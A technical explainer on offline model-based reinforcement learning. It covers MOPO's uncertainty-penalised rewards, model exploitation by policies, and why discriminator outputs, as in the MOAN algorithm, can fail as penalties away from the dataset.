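# Discriminator outputs as uncertainty penalties for learned dynamics models, and when they fail

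## Offline reinforcement learning with a learned model, and why rewards are penalised

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, to earn as much reward as possible over time. The policy usually learns by trial and error in its environment. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains the policy on a fixed dataset of transitions, without collecting more data. A transition (s, a, s', r) records the state, action, next state and reward for one step of experience. Another policy, called the behaviour policy, generated the data. It might be a human driver, a hospital's prescribing habits or a half-trained controller. Offline learning suits fields like healthcare and driving, where experiments on the live system are expensive or dangerous.

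Model-based methods first fit a dynamics model to the dataset. The model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. The policy then trains largely on transitions generated by the model, so it can try actions that the behaviour policy never took. But the model's predictions for those actions can't be checked against the dataset, and they may be badly wrong. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever they estimate that the model is unreliable. Most base this estimate on several models trained side by side. A less common approach trains a discriminator to distinguish real transitions from model-generated ones and uses its output to set the size of the penalty.

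### Training the model and the policy

The usual dynamics model is a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded next states as probable as possible under the predicted distributions. Most implementations train an ensemble of these networks, each starting from different random weights. For *MOPO* (model-based offline policy optimization), Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained seven networks and kept the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses the same procedure, starting with 128 networks.

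MOPO then generates rollouts, which are sequences of transitions produced by running the policy in the model. Each rollout starts from a state in the dataset. The policy picks an action, a randomly chosen member of the ensemble predicts the next state and reward, and the cycle repeats for a few steps. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic (a network that estimates the long-run reward of each action), learns from batches of 5% real and 95% generated transitions. On the standard benchmark tasks, rollouts last only one or five steps because each prediction depends on the previous one, so errors compound. Even a one-step rollout can mislead the critic, because its estimate for an action includes the long-run value of the predicted next state, and wrongly predicting a high-value state inflates that estimate.

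### Model exploitation

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step by walking, and future rewards shrink by a discount factor γ = 0.9 per step, so walking forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Running earns 2 per step, so running forever is worth 20. The dataset includes episodes that began with the robot already running, but none in which it leaps from a walk into a run. The model extrapolates and predicts that a leap earns 1 and leaves the robot running. In the real environment, the leap earns 1, but the robot falls over and earns nothing afterwards.

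In the model, leaping has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 and walking has a return of 10, so a policy trained there will leap. In the real environment, leaping has a return of 1. The difference of 18 comes from a single wrong prediction in a model that is accurate everywhere else.

Researchers call this model exploitation. Optimising the policy for predicted reward steers it towards regions where the model's errors raise that reward. Errors in the other direction do less damage. If the model had predicted a fall where the robot would really have run, the policy would have kept walking and missed a gain. In online training, the robot would leap, fall, and add the fall to its data, and refitting the model would correct the mistake. Offline, the mistake stays, which is why *RENEW* (2026) treats model exploitation as the form distribution shift takes in model-based offline learning. Exploitation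 is possible even when the model's average error is low. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an accurate model can still rank two policies in the opposite order from the true dynamics.

### The penalised reward and its lower bound

MOPO replaces the reward r(s, a) in every generated transition with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error at that state and action and the coefficient λ converts error into units of reward. Yu and colleagues show that if u is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its real return. Maximising the penalised return then pushes up a floor under real performance.

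The argument starts from a policy π that runs inside the model for j steps and in the real environment from then on. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected return through one thing only: the model, and no longer the environment, supplies one particular next state. Adding up these changes over all j gives an exact identity,

J_model(π) − J_real(π) = γ · E[G(s, a)].

Here J is the expected discounted return. G(s, a) is the expected real long-run value of the next state predicted by the model, minus that of the next state in the environment. E denotes a discounted sum over the state-action pairs that π visits in the model (its unnormalised occupancy there). For the robot, G is 20 − 0 at the leap and zero everywhere else, so γG equals the missing 18.

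G cannot be computed offline because it depends on values in the real environment. The proof therefore replaces it with an upper bound, c·d(s, a), where d is a distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one, and c reflects how far values can differ. Yu and colleagues prefer total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event and ranges from 0 to 1. With rewards between 0 and r_max, the constant is c = r_max/(1 − γ). They state the same constant for rewards that may fall to −r_max, but the range of values is then twice as wide, so c should double under this definition of the distance. They also give a version with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the predicted and true states lie. This version assumes that the value function changes smoothly with the state, which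 they say is generally impossible to verify in this setting.

Setting λ = γc yields the bound:

J_real(π) ≥ J_model(π) − λ · E[u(s, a)].

The inequality holds for a given policy provided that u(s, a) is at least the model's error d(s, a) at every state-action pair the policy visits in the model. Yu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that this is true for all states and actions. The weaker condition is only slightly easier to meet, because nobody knows before training which pairs the policy will visit. An estimator that is accurate on average over the dataset does not meet even the weaker condition.

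In the robot example r_max is 2, so c = 20 and λ = 18. The predicted and real outcomes of the leap do not overlap, so d = 1. With u = 1 at the leap and 0 elsewhere, leaping is worth 19 − 18 = 1 after the penalty, exactly its real return, and the policy walks. If the estimator gives the leap only 0.4, leaping is worth 19 − 7.2 = 11.8 and the policy leaps again, as it does for any value below 0.5. To be useful, u must be large where the model is wrong and also small where it is right. If u = 1 everywhere, the estimator satisfies the condition and the floor holds, but every policy loses the same 18/(1 − 0.9) = 180, so the ranking does not change and the policy still leaps.

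If the condition holds and the optimiser is perfect, then by MOPO's main theorem the trained policy's real return is at least that of any other policy π minus 2λ·E[u], where the expectation is taken along π's own path in the model. The subtracted term should be small for the behaviour policy, which collected the data, because the model was trained on plenty of data from the regions that policy visits. The trained policy should therefore do at least about as well as the behaviour policy.

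The u in the practical algorithm is the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts for the next state and reward, and Yu and colleagues say that it lacks theoretical guarantees. They leave λ to the user, who should raise it if u understates the true error and lower it if u overstates it. Their benchmark settings for λ range from 0.5 to 5. At a discount of 0.99, the total variation theory would give a λ of 99 times the maximum reward, but the two figures are hard to compare because a predicted standard deviation is not a total variation distance.

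*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff instead of a graded penalty. Wherever the model's total variation error is not guaranteed to be below a threshold, the model sends the policy to an absorbing HALT state with a large negative reward. In practice, the test compares the largest distance between any two ensemble members' predictions with a threshold, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

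### D4RL and what the penalty buys

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from D4RL, a benchmark suite by Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020). Its locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies: hopper (one leg), walker2d (two legs) and halfcheetah (a running animal in profile). Each body has several datasets, collected by different policies.

| Dataset | Source of the data | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
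| random | a randomly initialised policy | 1 million |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything recorded while training up to the medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | expert data and weaker data in equal parts | 2 million |

Normalised scores put tasks on a common scale: 100 × (return − random return)/(expert return − random return). A policy that acts at random scores 0, and an expert trained online with soft actor-critic scores 100. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists hopper's random and expert returns as −20.27 and 3,234.3, so a hopper policy with a return of 2,000 scores about 62.

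On halfcheetah medium-expert, MOPO scored 63.3, while MBPO, the unpenalised algorithm it builds on, scored 9.7. On hopper medium-expert, MBPO did better, with 56.0 to MOPO's 23.7, and plain imitation of the data scored 111.9. Yu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by removing only the penalty from MOPO. On halfcheetah medium-replay (which they call "mixed"), this made almost no difference to the average return, which was 6,409 without the penalty and 6,406 with it. The penalty mattered a great deal when they relabelled the rewards so that the policy had to go beyond the data. When the task was to jump and the data came from a halfcheetah that had only learned to run, the penalised version averaged 4,017, while the unpenalised version averaged −981 with a standard deviation of 5,625 across six training runs.

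These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would do in practice, because Yu and colleagues searched over rollout lengths and penalty coefficients and reported the best final performance. Fu and colleagues warn against tuning by trial in the simulator, since someone with only a dataset has no simulator.

### Missing data, random environments and the case for ensembles

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data about a state and action, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind pushing a drone about, and no amount of data removes it. MOPO's condition concerns only the model's error, so a model that predicts the correct distribution of outcomes needs no penalty, even in a random environment.

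MOPO's practical u mixes randomness in the environment with uncertainty from lack of data. On a gusty but well-recorded stretch, every network correctly predicts a large standard deviation, so the policy is penalised even though data is plentiful. Ensemble disagreement is instead the spread between the members' mean predictions. With ample data, these means converge even where there are gusts, but where data is sparse, the members' different starting weights leave them with different predictions. Later work often blurs this distinction. *UNIQ* (2026), for example, describes MOPO's penalty as ensemble disagreement. Yu and colleagues tried disagreement as a variant, and it matched the predicted standard deviation on D4RL data but did somewhat worse on the relabelled tasks. D4RL is a poor benchmark for comparing the two penalties, because Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment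 among the properties that it does not explore in depth.

Ensembles are the default partly because the networks that generate the rollouts also supply the uncertainty estimate, with almost no extra computation. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the usual empirical reason, that deep ensembles have tended to give more accurate and better-calibrated estimates than the alternatives while keeping computation manageable.

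The size of the ensemble's disagreement depends on the task, as *UNIQ* points out, so a penalty weight λ that works on one task may be wrong for the next. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) links inaccurate uncertainty estimates to worse policies and weak generalisation. Computation also becomes a problem when the dynamics model is large, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training an ensemble of diffusion models, which generate predictions by removing noise step by step, computationally daunting. Perhaps the most basic problem is that disagreement compares the networks only with one another. They share an architecture and a dataset, so they can all make the same mistake.

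A discriminator compares generated transitions with recorded ones. It needs only one dynamics model, and its output lies between 0 and 1 on every task. In the ideal case, that output also encodes a density ratio, which is how much more probable a transition is in the real data than among the model's outputs. The MOAN algorithm turns the discriminator's output into the reward penalty. However, the dataset also limits the discriminator. When the model predicts a leap and the dataset contains no real one, the discriminator has no real example to compare it with.

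It is unclear how much a better estimator would improve returns. Yu and colleagues also ran MOPO with the model's true prediction error, taken from the simulator, as the penalty. This raised the return on halfcheetah medium-replay by 9%, to 6,984, but on the jumping task the return was 3,819, slightly below the heuristic's. Two tasks are weak evidence, but they do not suggest that the quality of u is always what limits these methods.

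### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Papers on discriminator penalties often call their training adversarial in the same sense as generative adversarial networks: a classifier learns to separate real examples from generated ones, and the generator may learn to fool it. In offline reinforcement learning, the word can also describe training a dynamics model against the policy. In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) alternate between updating the policy to raise its expected return and updating the model to lower that return while still fitting the dataset. The dataset constrains the model where there are data, but elsewhere its predictions shift towards bad outcomes for the policy. By contrast, training a generator against a discriminator encourages realistic predictions but does nothing to make them pessimistic. RAMBO has no classifier, and it avoids uncertainty estimates because Rigter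 and colleagues consider them unreliable for neural networks. The approach is still in use, and *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) calls RAMBO its most popular representative while proposing a more stable way to update the model.

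## What a discriminator's output measures, and what it does not

A discriminator's output D is its estimate of the probability that a transition is real rather than generated by the dynamics model. If training works perfectly, D depends only on the ratio of how common the transition is among the real examples to how common it is among the generated ones. Under some conditions, this ratio indicates how wrong the model is or how far a transition lies from the data, but in offline reinforcement learning those conditions often don't hold where a penalty matters most.

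### The objective and its ideal answer

Write x for a transition, p(x) for its probability density among real transitions, and q(x) for its density among the generated ones, which serve as negatives (examples of the "not real" class). Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

E_{x∼p}[ln D(x)] + E_{x∼q}[ln(1 − D(x))].

This is the binary cross-entropy loss with its sign flipped. The first term grows when real transitions get high outputs, and the second grows when generated transitions get low ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced this objective for training image generators and derived the ideal discriminator in a few lines.

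Since D can take a different value at every x, each point can be treated separately. A single point contributes p ln D + q ln(1 − D) to the objective. The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

A transition that is three times as common in the real data as among the negatives gets 0.75, and one that is equally common in both gets 0.5. Dividing D* by 1 − D* cancels the shared denominator, so the log-odds equal the log density ratio:

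ln(D*/(1 − D*)) = ln(p(x)/q(x)).

In most networks, the log-odds are the output of the last layer, before a sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) trains a discriminator to separate real images from an image generator's outputs, then fine-tunes the generator with the log-odds as its reward and a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. With an exact density ratio and the right penalty weight, the fine-tuned generator would reproduce the data distribution.

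The formula for D* assumes equal numbers of real and generated examples. If a share π of the examples is real, the log-odds shift by ln(π/(1 − π)). MOPO's policy updates use a mix with 5% real data. A discriminator trained on that mix would have its log-odds shifted by −2.9 and would output 0.05 instead of 0.5 for a perfect model's transitions. Subtracting the shift restores the density ratio, so over-sampling or under-sampling a class leaves the final ratio unchanged, as *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out. However, *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical experiments in which trained classifiers gave severely biased ratios when the samples were unequal or the two distributions barely overlapped in some regions.

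Goodfellow and colleagues also substitute D* back into the objective. The maximum value is

−ln 4 + 2·JS(p, q),

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute it, take the 50:50 mixture of p and q, measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average log density ratio) from each distribution to the mixture, and average the two results. In terms of the usual loss per example on balanced data, the ideal discriminator's loss is ln 2 − JS. A loss of ln 2, about 0.693, means that the two sets are indistinguishable. A loss of zero means that they do not overlap at all, and JS is then at its upper limit of ln 2, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) also gives. A trained discriminator is never quite ideal, so ln 2 minus its expected loss on fresh data is an underestimate of the true divergence.

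The divergence is one number for two whole distributions, while a reward penalty needs a value for each transition. The proof also doesn't determine the discriminator's output for every transition. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator "does not need to be defined outside" the regions where real or generated examples can occur. Outside those regions, p and q are both zero, so p/(p + q) is 0/0 and changing D has no effect on the training objective.

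### Two factors in one ratio

The density of a transition is the density of its state-action pair multiplied by the density of the next state given that pair. For real transitions these are the data's occupancy ρ_data and the true dynamics T. For generated transitions they are the rollout occupancy ρ_roll and the model's dynamics T̂. The ratio therefore splits in two:

p(s, a, s')/q(s, a, s') = [ρ_data(s, a)/ρ_roll(s, a)] × [T(s'|s, a)/T̂(s'|s, a)].

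If the discriminator also takes the reward as input, the second factor includes the reward along with the next state. Taking logs turns the product into a sum.

The first factor compares how often the dataset and the rollouts visit a state-action pair. Only the second factor concerns the model's error. MOPO's lower bound requires a penalty at least as large as the model's total variation distance d(s, a) from the true dynamics. Writing w for the second factor, this distance is exactly

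d(s, a) = E_{s'∼T̂}[max(0, 1 − w(s, a, s'))].

The model's error at a state and action is an average over the next states that the model might predict, so even an ideal discriminator's output for a single transition does not give that error. If the model is right, w is 1 for all of those next states and d is 0. For the robot's leap, w is 0 at the predicted outcome and d is 1.

The occupancy factor can create the appearance of an error or hide a real one. Suppose the model is exactly right at some state-action pair, but the rollouts visit that pair ten times as often as the dataset does. The ratio is 0.1 and D* is 0.09, so an accurate prediction looks fake. Now suppose the model makes a certain next state ten times too likely, at a pair that the dataset visits ten times as often as the rollouts do. The factors cancel and D* is 0.5, the same output a perfect model would get with matching occupancies.

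*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several uncertainty penalties with the true dynamics error and with distribution shift, and found a stronger correlation with the error. Those penalties came from dynamics models, so the result is little evidence about discriminators, but it shows that a penalty can track one quantity better than the other. The DARC and DARA algorithms estimate the occupancy factor with a second classifier, which takes only states and actions as input, and subtract it.

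### The choice of negatives

The MOAN algorithm in *Model-based Offline Policy Optimization with Adversarial Network* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains the discriminator to distinguish real transitions in the dataset from the model's predictions. This stage does not use the policy. The model predicts a next state and reward for state-action pairs from the dataset, so both classes contain the same pairs and the occupancy factor is 1. The ideal output is then T/(T + T̂), which depends only on the dynamics.

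This is the cleanest signal of model error that a single discriminator can give, but it exists only for state-action pairs that the dataset covers. MOAN's second stage applies the discriminator to policy rollouts, which may include pairs outside the dataset. The robot's dataset contains no leap, so the discriminator was trained on neither a real leap nor a generated one. Its output for a leap depends on how the network extrapolates from other transitions. That output could well be high, because the predicted next state is a running robot and the dataset contains many of those.

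Negatives from policy rollouts would fill this gap. If the policy leaps, leaps appear only among the generated examples, so D* is 0. That is the right output here, but D* would also be 0 if the model had predicted the leap perfectly. Wherever the policy does something that the dataset lacks, the occupancy factor is zero, so D* is 0 however accurate the prediction is.

*Beyond the training set* (2023) uses this property deliberately in protein design. An optimiser searches for sequences that a fitted model predicts will have a desirable trait, much as policy optimisation searches for actions with high predicted reward. A classifier compares the training sequences with the optimiser's proposals, and its output serves as an out-of-distribution score. That problem has no dynamics factor, so the score measures only how unlike the training sequences a proposal is. In offline reinforcement learning,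 the same choice of negatives would penalise good extrapolation as well as bad.

A third option is random noise spread evenly over a bounded region. The density q is then constant, so the log-odds are the log density of the data plus a constant.

| Negatives | What the ideal log-odds measure | Where they have a value |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictions at dataset state-action pairs | true dynamics against model dynamics | at pairs that the dataset covers |
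| Policy rollouts in the model | dynamics ratio and occupancy ratio combined | wherever the dataset or the policy goes |
| Uniform noise in a box | density of the real data | throughout the box |

The objective Yang and colleagues give trains their adversary to separate real samples from generated ones, although they describe it as separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution samples. These distinctions differ because an accurate prediction at a familiar state-action pair is generated but in distribution, and a real fall is out of distribution if the dataset contains nothing like it. If the model matched the true dynamics perfectly across the dataset, the ideal output would be 0.5 at every point there, so it could not be used to tell where the dataset ends.

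### A density ratio is not a density

A one-dimensional example makes this difference concrete. Let the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the model generate values with mean 0.5 and the same standard deviation. The squared terms in the two log densities cancel, leaving a straight line:

ln(p(x)/q(x)) = 0.125 − 0.5x.

| x | Ideal log-odds | Ideal D |
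|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5.125 | 0.994 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.469 |
| 10 | −4.875 | 0.008 |

The points −10 and 10 are equally far from the centre of the real data, and a sample of any realistic size would contain neither. Yet an ideal discriminator's output is close to 1 (real) at −10 and close to 0 (generated) at 10. At x = −10, both densities are tiny, but p is about 168 times as large as q because the model's mean lies slightly further away. A penalty of 1 − D would be 0.006 there and 0.469 at x = 0, so the value where the real data are densest would receive nearly 80 times the penalty of a value ten standard deviations away.

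The discriminator's loss does not reveal this. The divergence between these two distributions is only about 0.03, so the ideal loss is about 0.66, close to the loss from random guessing. Points near −10 and 10 almost never occur, so they barely affect the average loss.

Whether D falls or rises at distant points depends on how the model is wrong. If the model has the right mean but twice the true standard deviation, the log-odds are ln 2 − 0.375x², so D falls towards 0 in both directions and detects distant points. If the model is overconfident, with the right mean but half the true standard deviation, the log-odds are −ln 2 + 1.5x², so D rises towards 1 in both directions and the discriminator rates every distant point as real.

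### Trained networks away from their data

The ideal formula gives a definite answer wherever either density is above zero, but a trained network must extrapolate at points far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that in ReLU networks, the most common type, confidence in one class approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost every direction. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) within each one. An input moving out from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The gap between the outputs for different classes then grows in proportion to distance, which pushes the confidence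 toward 1.

A discriminator is the two-class case. If it uses ReLU units, its log-odds eventually follow a straight line, as in the Gaussian example, and D approaches 0 or 1 depending on the sign of the slope, which comes from fitting data elsewhere. Hein and colleagues add that rescaling the outputs after training, a standard calibration technique, cannot prevent this.

A network built from bump-shaped functions centred on training points provably assigns about equal probability to every class far from the data. For a discriminator, that would mean an output near 0.5, which would avoid false certainty. But a perfectly modelled transition also gives 0.5, so the output alone cannot distinguish a transition that is common in both the real and model-generated data from one that is absent from both.

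The theorem should be applied to dynamics models with caution, because it concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, while a simulated robot's joint angles and speeds have physical limits. But Hein and colleagues found the same behaviour at moderate distances. They multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1. When they clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range, the classifier still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them.

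The location of the negatives matters as much as the type of network. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) studied this with two round clusters of two-dimensional data, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. They counted anything more than three standard deviations from both centres as out of distribution. When they placed negatives close around the clusters and gave them their own class, the classifier correctly rejected test points throughout a square 100 units wide. When they instead trained the classifier to be undecided about the same negatives, it was highly confident about many distant points.

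A discriminator resembles the successful version because its negatives have their own class, but the negatives in that test surrounded the data. Vernekar and colleagues then tested whether a generative adversarial network could produce such negatives. They trained one together with the classifier, using an extra term that pushed the generator towards the edge of the data. Even after much tuning, the generated points lacked variety, covered only part of the boundary, and did little to improve detection. An earlier demonstration by other researchers had looked better, but its classifier had already trained on suitable boundary points.

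The evidence for this failure is a set of plots, with no measured coverage rate, but it comes from an easy case. The problem had two dimensions, and the generator's training objective explicitly rewarded finding the boundary. A dynamics model's objective doesn't reward this, so the location of its predictions depends on its errors. In the Gaussian example, the predictions were all shifted to the right.

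Another experiment is more favourable to discriminators. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, compared a discriminator with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The training data were 10,000 synthetic images of 40 × 40 pixels, half of them showing a single bright event on a noisy background. The Bayesian network predicted the event's brightness, and its uncertainty was the spread of its predictions over repeated draws of the weights. It rejected any image whose uncertainty exceeded the 95th percentile on held-out normal images. The discriminator came from a generative adversarial network with a comparable architecture. Ancell and colleagues averaged the results over five training runs of each.

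In the first test, Ancell and colleagues turned a growing share of pixels black or white. The discriminator and the Bayesian network detected similar proportions of the corrupted images, except when between 5% and 30% of the pixels were corrupted. In the second test, they blended the images with photographs from ImageNet. The discriminator detected more of these than the Bayesian network, whose detection rate levelled off at roughly 60% to 70%. (They also describe 60% to 70% as the share of photographs that the Bayesian network missed, which contradicts that figure.) The Bayesian network did have the practical advantage of supplying both the predictions and the uncertainty.

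So a discriminator can detect inputs that it never trained on. But scattered black and white pixels and photographs of everyday objects are very different from images of a bright spot. This type of generator also produces poor images early in training, so its discriminator probably saw many crude fakes. MOAN's model also learns by maximum likelihood on the dataset, and its errors are plausible-looking next states. The experiment does not test whether a discriminator would detect such errors.

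A discriminator can classify held-out examples accurately and still make a poor reward function. Beltran-Velez and colleagues compared four discriminators as reward functions for their image generator. Two had a small trainable layer or network on top of frozen features from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. The third was a fully fine-tuned DINOv2, and the fourth had the same architecture but was trained from scratch. The fourth reached 95% validation accuracy but produced the worst results when its log-odds served as the reward. They warn that a discriminator may separate the classes by artefacts unrelated to the properties of interest.

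Such artefacts can be real differences between p and q, so even an ideal discriminator would use them. For example, a dynamics model might predict slightly smoother joint angles than real sensors record. This difference would be easy to detect but harmless to the policy, while a rare but disastrous error, such as the missing fall, might hardly affect the discriminator's accuracy.

### Broader negatives and their limits

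Training on more varied negatives is the natural remedy for these problems, and in the ideal case it works well. Suppose that uniform noise between −20 and 20 replaces half of the generated negatives in the Gaussian example. D* is then practically 0 at x = −10 and x = 10, because the real density there is negligible compared with that of the noise. Near the data, the model's predictions still dominate the negatives. At x = 0, D* is 0.68, close to the 0.65 that a perfect model would get with this mixture. One discriminator can therefore compare the learned dynamics with the real ones where there is data and detect the absence of data elsewhere.

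Experiments support part of this. When Vernekar and colleagues spread their training negatives uniformly over the square, both types of classifier separated the clusters from everything else. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the classifier to give all classes equal probability on them. This cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on fresh noise from 82.5% to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, without reducing its accuracy on the original task.

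That success did not hold when Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the version that gave the highest confidence. The average went back up to 98.5%, and including this search in training brought it down to 11.2%. Neither training method helped with images that resembled the training data. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with different classes, average confidence was 76.4% with ordinary training, 76.1% with noise and 76.4% with noise and search. A dynamics model's wrong next state is more like an unfamiliar photograph than like noise, because the model has learned to produce realistic states.

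Negative samples cover the space around the data less well as the number of dimensions grows. A box twice as wide as the data in each direction has four times the volume in two dimensions and about a million times the volume in twenty. Almost all negatives sampled uniformly from the twenty-dimensional box would fall far from the data, and few would mark the boundary. Vernekar and colleagues point out that a finite sample cannot represent all the space outside the data if the input space is unbounded.

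Negatives far from the data are also too easy to classify. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that a classifier can separate images from noise very accurately without learning anything meaningful about images. The density estimate in the last row of the table above is then correct in theory but poor in practice. One remedy is to add intermediate distributions between the data and the noise and train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, but according to the paper, this still fails on datasets more complicated than handwritten digits.

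Part of the difficulty, according to *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, 2023), is that a binary classifier must give ratios at points unlike those it trained on when the two distributions are far apart. The paper proposes a single classifier with several extra classes, whose distributions overlap both of the original ones. This classifier outperformed existing estimators on synthetic and real datasets. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) uses a different kind of estimator but also reports log ratios that explode when the distributions share little support. It suggests plotting histograms of the ratios to help detect this problem.

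Placing negatives near the boundary is more efficient than scattering them. In a follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, to find the directions in which the training images vary. They made some negatives by moving images in other directions, and others by decoding points from the sparse outer regions of the compressed space. They then set each detector to accept 95% of normal handwritten digits and measured how many foreign images it let through.

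| Foreign images | Constructed boundary negatives | Negatives from an adversarial generator |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 1.6% | 31.0% |
| Printed letters (NotMNIST) | 0.0% | 26.5% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gap is large on realistic images and absent on noise, which suggests that noise is a poor test. Better coverage may not explain the whole gap, because the detector with constructed negatives had a separate class for them, while the other was trained to give uncertain predictions on its negatives. The earlier two-dimensional experiment showed that this choice matters.

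The right negatives may also depend on the classifier. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021), in *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, argue that generic noise misses a network's specific weaknesses, and that boundary samples from an adversarial generator may not be out of distribution. Their method searches for inputs on which a trained classifier is confident, then fine-tunes the classifier to be less certain about them. Their classifiers sort images into several classes, so the method would need adapting to correct a real-versus-generated discriminator.

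Even perfect coverage would not solve the occupancy problem. There are no real transitions away from the dataset, so broad negatives push D towards 0 there whether or not the model predicts correctly. D would give a low output to the robot's impossible leap, but also to an accurately predicted leap that the behaviour policy never tried.

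## A discriminator as the reward penalty: the MOAN algorithm

MOAN uses the same discriminator to train both the dynamics model and the policy. The dynamics model trains adversarially, learning to make predictions that the discriminator classifies as real. During policy training, the discriminator's output becomes part of the reward penalty. The penalty formula that Yang and colleagues print grows as a transition looks more real, which is the opposite of what their text describes. They report that MOAN beats MOPO on all twelve D4RL datasets they tried, but most of that lead disappears against more recent MOPO scores.

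### Stage 1: training the model and the discriminator together

The dynamics model is an ensemble of Gaussian networks, as in MOPO. The discriminator is a small two-layer network that takes a whole transition (s, a, s', r) and outputs D. It maximises the cross-entropy objective from the previous section, with the model's predictions as negatives. The dynamics model minimises

L = E_real[−ln T̂(s', r | s, a)] + α · E_model[ln(1 − D(s, a, ŝ', r̂))],

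where ŝ' and r̂ are the predicted next state and reward. The first term is ordinary maximum likelihood. The second falls as D rises on the model's predictions, so it favours predictions that fool the discriminator. The coefficient α sets its weight. At α = 0, the discriminator has no influence on the model, and stage 1 is MOPO's model training with a classifier fitted alongside.

Each iteration samples recorded transitions, updates the model and then updates the discriminator. Training stops when the model has converged.

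The value of α doesn't affect the final model if the discriminator is ideal, the model is flexible enough and there is enough data. Minimising the second term then amounts to minimising 2α times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and predicted transitions, while maximum likelihood minimises a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the same two distributions. Both divergences are zero when the model matches the true dynamics, so the same model minimises both terms.

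The coefficient matters when the model cannot match the true dynamics. Suppose a robot's foot lands on a ridge and always slips off, left or right with equal probability. A single Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood has its mean in the middle and spreads wide enough to cover both sides, so many of its predictions show the foot staying on the ridge. A discriminator can easily classify these as generated. The adversarial term then pulls the Gaussian towards one side, where its predictions look real, but the Gaussian then covers the other side poorly.

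The adversarial loss does not directly reward diversity, and in the ridge example it makes the model's samples less diverse. Yang and colleagues argue instead that maximum likelihood overfits the region covered by the dataset, and that the adversarial loss makes the samples more diverse.

The MOAN paper's evidence is a plot comparing its model's predictions with those of MOPO's model. The researchers trained the two models separately on hopper data, drew 10,000 random samples from the real environment, and had each model predict the next states. They then mapped the states into two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but distorts larger distances. The real states fell within the region of MOAN's predictions and more often outside the region of MOPO's. This suggests that MOAN's model has better coverage, but the plot compares only the overall sets of states. It would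 look the same if a model produced the right collection of next states but matched them to the wrong actions.

### Stage 2: penalising the rollouts

MOAN freezes both networks before policy training begins. It then generates rollouts and runs soft actor-critic much as MOPO does, but with a different penalty. The recorded transitions keep their original rewards.

The reward of a generated transition becomes

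r̃ = r − η · (Σ(s, a) + √(2·D(s, a, ŝ', r̂))),

where Σ is the variance predicted by the dynamics model and η is the penalty weight, the counterpart of MOPO's λ. Yang and colleagues describe the first term as the model's internal error and the second as the gap between the model and the real world.

MOAN therefore adds a discriminator to the usual uncertainty estimate, keeping both the ensemble and the penalty based on predicted spread. This gives up one attraction of using a discriminator, which is that it could work with a single dynamics model. Yang and colleagues name the discriminator's extra computation as a major limitation.

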